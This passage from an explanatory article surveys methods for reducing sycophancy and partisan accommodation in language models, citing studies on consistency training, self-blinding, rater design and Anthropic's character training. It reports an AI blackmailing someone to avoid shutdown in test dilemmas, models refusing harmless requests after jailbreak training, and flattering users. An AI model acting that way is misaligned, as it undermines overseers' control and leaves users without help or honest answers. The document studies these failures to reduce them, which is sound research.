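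The method works best for verdicts on settled facts. A developer could attribute the same claims about past temperatures to climate sceptics and to climate campaigners, and train the model to give the same correct answer in both cases. This won't work for questions about how many jobs a minimum wage eliminates, because nobody has a correct answer to train on.

A developer can also change the reward. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, looked inside reward models for patterns that mark sycophantic answers and penalised those answers. In outline:

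adjusted reward = original reward − penalty × strength of the sycophancy markers

Training on the adjusted reward made several open models less sycophantic. But the developer needs labelled examples of sycophancy to find the markers. If the examples all show blatant agreement, the penalty may miss an answer that merely fails to tell the organiser about cuts in hours.

### The same answer with and without the cue

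Developers can use consistency training without knowing the correct answer. The model first answers a plain question, such as whether a higher minimum wage would help low-paid workers. The developer then adds a cue about the user before the question, such as "I organise care workers", and trains the model to give the same answer.

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of this method. One trains the model to write the same words with and without the cue. The other trains the model to keep its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads, close to those for the plain question. The test used multiple-choice general-knowledge questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. The table shows how often each model avoided choosing that answer.

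| Model | Before training | After training on words | After training on activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

The four Gemma models improved by about 10 to 15 percentage points. Gemini had less room to improve, and training on activations hardly helped it. Accuracy on the plain questions never fell by more than 2.5 points, perhaps partly because each model was trained on its own answers. When the researchers instead trained Gemini on answers from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, its accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4%.

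On contested questions, consistency training preserves the model's plain answer, including any political lean. If its plain answer on the minimum wage leans left, the organiser and the owner will both get that answer. Irpan and colleagues warn of a similar problem with safety, since a model could become consistently unsafe, and they kept only the examples that the model had handled well without the cue. A developer who wants a neutral synthesis should therefore correct the plain answer before training the model to give it consistently.

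The model may also learn to ignore context that matters. Irpan and colleagues used the same method against jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request so that the model will comply. After training on words, attacks on Gemini succeeded 2.9% of the time on one test, down from 67.8%. But Gemini also answered fewer harmless requests that looked harmful, 73.1% on another test, down from 98.1%. Milder settings reduced both effects. An assistant that had learned to ignore camps too thoroughly might give a shop owner advice meant for a large employer, or answer a Catholic's question about Catholic teaching with a survey of what every church teaches.

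To reduce this risk, a developer could include examples in which the cue should change the answer. It would also help to have a grader check that the answers with and without the cue state the same facts with the same confidence and raise the same serious objections. The assistant could still vary its examples and tone. Training it to repeat its plain answer word for word would remove the organiser's care-home example along with any slant.

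### Answering before knowing who asked

An assistant can also get its plain answer when the user asks the question. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, had models consult a fresh copy of themselves that saw the question without the biasing details. This method, self-blinding, needs no further training.

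The researchers wrote 60 disputes between two people, such as roommates who disagree about when to wash up. Every prompt included both people's accounts in full, and the researchers varied only the order of the accounts and which one was labelled as the user's. The models, GPT-4.1 and the small Qwen2.5-7B, had to pick a side, and on average both strongly favoured the user. The blinded copies were given the same accounts under labels such as "Person D" and "Person Q".

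GPT-4.1 accepted its copy's verdict in 79% of cases, which greatly reduced its bias. Some bias remained because it accepted the verdict more often when the copy sided with the user (83%) than when it didn't (76%). Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic. The seven-point gap shows that the label still mattered, but it is weak evidence about what a model knows or intends. Self-blinding also leaves a record, so a developer can see each case in which the assistant overruled its copy.

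The researchers had to supply the copies' verdicts themselves. When the models could choose whether to consult a copy about these disputes, they rarely did, and when they did, they often gave it too little information. Christian and Mazor suggest that training could make models better at consulting copies.

Self-blinding could work well for the organiser and the owner. The assistant would send its copy only the factual question about the minimum wage and keep the copy's claims about pay and jobs. It would then use what it knows about the user to choose examples and give advice. But people also reveal their camp through their wording, so the assistant would have to replace "starvation wages" with "low wages" before consulting the copy, and a careless replacement could change the question. Answers would also take longer and cost more.

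### Standing instructions

Rewriting the assistant's standing instructions, or system prompt, is much easier than retraining the model. OpenAI did this when its GPT-4o update turned out to flatter users. Anthropic includes its political guidelines in the system prompt for its Claude app and says they can make a substantial difference but aren't foolproof.

Instructions can overshoot. Christian and Mazor tested several on GPT-4.1, using the same 60 disputes. The table shows how much more the model supported a position when it was labeled as the user's than when it was labeled as the other person's. The values are in log-odds, so each point multiplies the odds by about 2.7, and zero means the label made no difference on average.

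| Instruction to GPT-4.1 | Average bias towards the user |
|---|---|
| None | +9.34 |
| Ignore which side is the user's, or imagine not knowing | between +2.5 and +6.6 |
| Don't be sycophantic or favour the user | −5.94 |

The last instruction turned GPT-4.1 into a contrarian that favoured the other person. Qwen stayed heavily biased towards the user whatever the instruction.

Models are also bad at answering as if they hadn't seen a piece of information. In another experiment, Christian and Mazor asked for decisions about loans, promotions and similar matters, with and without the applicant's race and gender. Including those details moved GPT-4.1's answers by an average of 3.85 points on the same scale. When the researchers asked it to answer as if it had never seen the details, the gap grew to 9.24 points.

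System prompts seem better at changing a model's usual stance than at making it treat two users alike. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall found that instructing models to be neutral made their answers seem less slanted. But Fu and colleagues found that giving models political personas barely reduced users' influence. The personas specified what the models should believe but didn't include an instruction to resist the user, so a better prompt might reduce that influence more.

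### Raters from the camp that the answer describes

An organiser who asks for the owners' case and then rates two versions of it may prefer the one that is easier to dismiss. Owners would be better raters. As in an Ideological Turing Test, they could choose the version they would more readily accept as their own, and a reward model could learn from their choices.

The person who asks and the person who rates should come from different camps, because flattering the organiser wins no points from an owner.

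Owners can say whether a description is authentic, but they may be poor judges of the argument's strength because they already accept its conclusion. Organisers could judge its strength by choosing the version they would find harder to answer. The developer could train answers to "Why do owners oppose this?" on the owners' ratings, and answers to "What is the best argument against my view?" on the organisers' ratings.

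Raters from a camp may reward exaggeration. Owners might prefer "every study finds heavy job losses" to an accurate summary, so someone should remove false answers before the owners see them. The developer should also limit length, so that the model can't get higher ratings just by adding claims. The raters should represent the whole camp. If all of them are libertarians, the model may leave out owners who have no objection in principle but can't afford the payroll.

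Because frequentist statisticians would be harder to recruit than shop owners, a developer might have a language model play the statisticians. But models tend to exaggerate how common a group's main opinion is, so the assistant could learn to satisfy a caricature of frequentists.

### Approval from both camps

To train a neutral synthesis, a developer can have both camps rate the same answer and use the lower of their two average ratings as the reward:

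reward = min(organisers' average rating, owners' average rating)

The table applies this formula to four invented answers about the minimum wage, which equal numbers of organisers and owners rated from 0 to 10.

| Answer | Organisers | Owners | Average | Lower rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The labour case | 9.5 | 4 | 6.75 | 4 |
| The employers' case | 3 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| "This is a complex issue" | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
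| A detailed synthesis | 6.5 | 6 | 6.25 | 6 |

Ranking answers by their average rating puts the labour case first, because the organisers like it more than the owners dislike it, while ranking them by the lower of the two groups' ratings puts the synthesis first. The assistant could then improve its score only by winning over the owners, because pleasing the organisers more would not raise the lower rating.

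Unlike the average, the lower rating doesn't favour the camp with more raters. If 80% of the raters were organisers, the average for the labour case would rise to 8.4, but its lower rating would still be 4. This reward also discourages accommodation, because an assistant that gives organisers the labour case will score badly when owners rate that answer. The reward resembles Stray's proposal to judge neutrality by equal approval. The Habermas Machine already predicts how individuals will rank a statement, so predicting how a camp will rate an answer seems feasible.

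Rewarding answers by the lower of the two camps' ratings risks encouraging blandness. "This is a complex issue" ranks last by average rating but second by lower rating, because neither camp minds it much. A model that hasn't yet learned to write a good synthesis may produce platitudes instead. The developer could ask raters whether they learned anything from an answer, and give no reward if they didn't.

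A camp that rates harshly can also distort the result. Suppose the owners mark every answer three points lower. The lower of the synthesis's two ratings is now 3, the same as for the employers' case, although none of the answers has changed. The developer can correct for general harshness by comparing each camp's ratings with its own average, but that won't stop owners from deliberately marking down any answer that treats organisers fairly.

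Both camps may also approve of a false answer. If one camp denies a settled fact, the assistant can earn a higher reward by hedging about it. The developer should therefore reject inaccurate answers first and use the camps' ratings only to choose among the rest.

### Anthropic's character training

Anthropic uses a method called character training, in which reinforcement learning rewards Claude for answers that fit a list of written traits. It has published several traits about politics that it has used since early 2024, all written in Claude's voice. They say that Claude should:

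- avoid rhetoric that could unduly change people's political views or serve as propaganda
- discuss politics objectively, without strong partisan stances on complex issues
- explain different perspectives instead of defending only the liberal or only the conservative one
- answer so that nobody could identify it as liberal or conservative
- offer information instead of personal opinions on subjects such as abortion and gun control
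- respect traditional values and institutions alongside progressive views
- not push people to challenge their perspectives.

Most of these traits favour a neutral synthesis. The last one discourages Claude from arguing back unasked, on the grounds that "my role is to inform, not to guide personal development". It also requires Claude to present objective data, so Claude can still mention to the organiser that employers sometimes cut hours, but it shouldn't suggest that the organiser needs to think again. Training could blur this distinction, because the easiest way to avoid seeming pushy is to leave the objection out, and an assistant that does so for both camps is accommodating them.

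The first trait could also conflict with Anthropic's aim for Claude to make the best case for most viewpoints on request, since a persuasive essay can serve as propaganda. Anthropic calls the process experimental and regularly revises the traits, so the current list may differ.

Scoring each answer separately may miss a small slant towards the user. A developer could instead score the answers to the organiser and the owner together, and lower the reward for both if the answers give different facts or objections.

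Anthropic says it uses character training to make Claude even-handed, then reinforces this with the system prompt. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored well on even-handedness without standing instructions, so training alone can produce a high score. That result doesn't show how much character training contributed compared with the rest of Claude's training.

### Does the training carry over to new situations?

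Anthropic says that Claude also uses the company's constitution to produce training data, including material that helps future models understand the document, conversations in which it might be relevant, responses that reflect its values, and rankings of possible responses. Anthropic's earlier constitution listed separate principles. The current one explains the reasons behind them, because Anthropic thinks a model that understands the reasons will handle unfamiliar situations better.

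*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this, though not about politics. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional dilemmas in which an AI could, for example, blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. They then trained it on different kinds of examples and measured how often it still misbehaved. The table gives the amount of training text in tokens (words or parts of words).

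| Training examples | Amount of text | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More examples of that kind | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

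The model learned much less from examples of good behaviour alone than from examples that also gave reasons. The advice examples were the most efficient, although they resembled the test least. The model trained on them also did best on a broader audit of misbehaviour, while training on dilemmas like those in the test did little to improve behaviour elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on such dilemmas makes problems harder to detect without removing them.

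Claude wrote each user's request and a first draft of the advice, then reread the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the advice to fit it. Without that rewrite, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

For contested questions, developers should perhaps avoid training an assistant only on pairs of questions like those in the test. They could instead train it to advise a teacher, with reasons, on how to present the minimum-wage debate fairly, then check whether it treats organisers and owners alike. Bayesians and frequentists would make a harder check, since few of the political traits are informative about them.

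A model that knows a principle may not follow it. After training on documents about the constitution, models answered differently when Kutasov and colleagues asked what Claude thinks than when they asked "what do you think". Similarly, an assistant might describe even-handedness perfectly and still slant its answer to the owner.

A later assessment from Anthropic is less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results from May, which show that some kinds of training carry over much better than others, but it is a reason to doubt that a trait about abortion and gun control will affect how Claude discusses drug trials. Lindsey also reports that newer models can solve more problems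 without writing out their reasoning, so a developer can't rely on the written reasoning to show whether the user's camp influenced an answer.

Once developers have a good test, AI may be able to find the training method. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents propose and test ways to reduce ten failures, including sycophancy. Each training run took about 30 minutes on a single chip. The best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers. They also worked on a test the agents hadn't trained for, in longer conversations, and on larger models.

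Accommodation could be a suitable target for automated researchers, but they would optimise whatever the developer measured. If the test used only stated opinions, the resulting model might keep its answer when a user argues against it but still change it when the user is labelled a "shop owner". It is also unclear how long the gains would last. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of constitutional training survived further reinforcement learning, but the later training was itself aimed at preventing harm. Anthropic says the study of automated researchers didn't test whether improvements persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.
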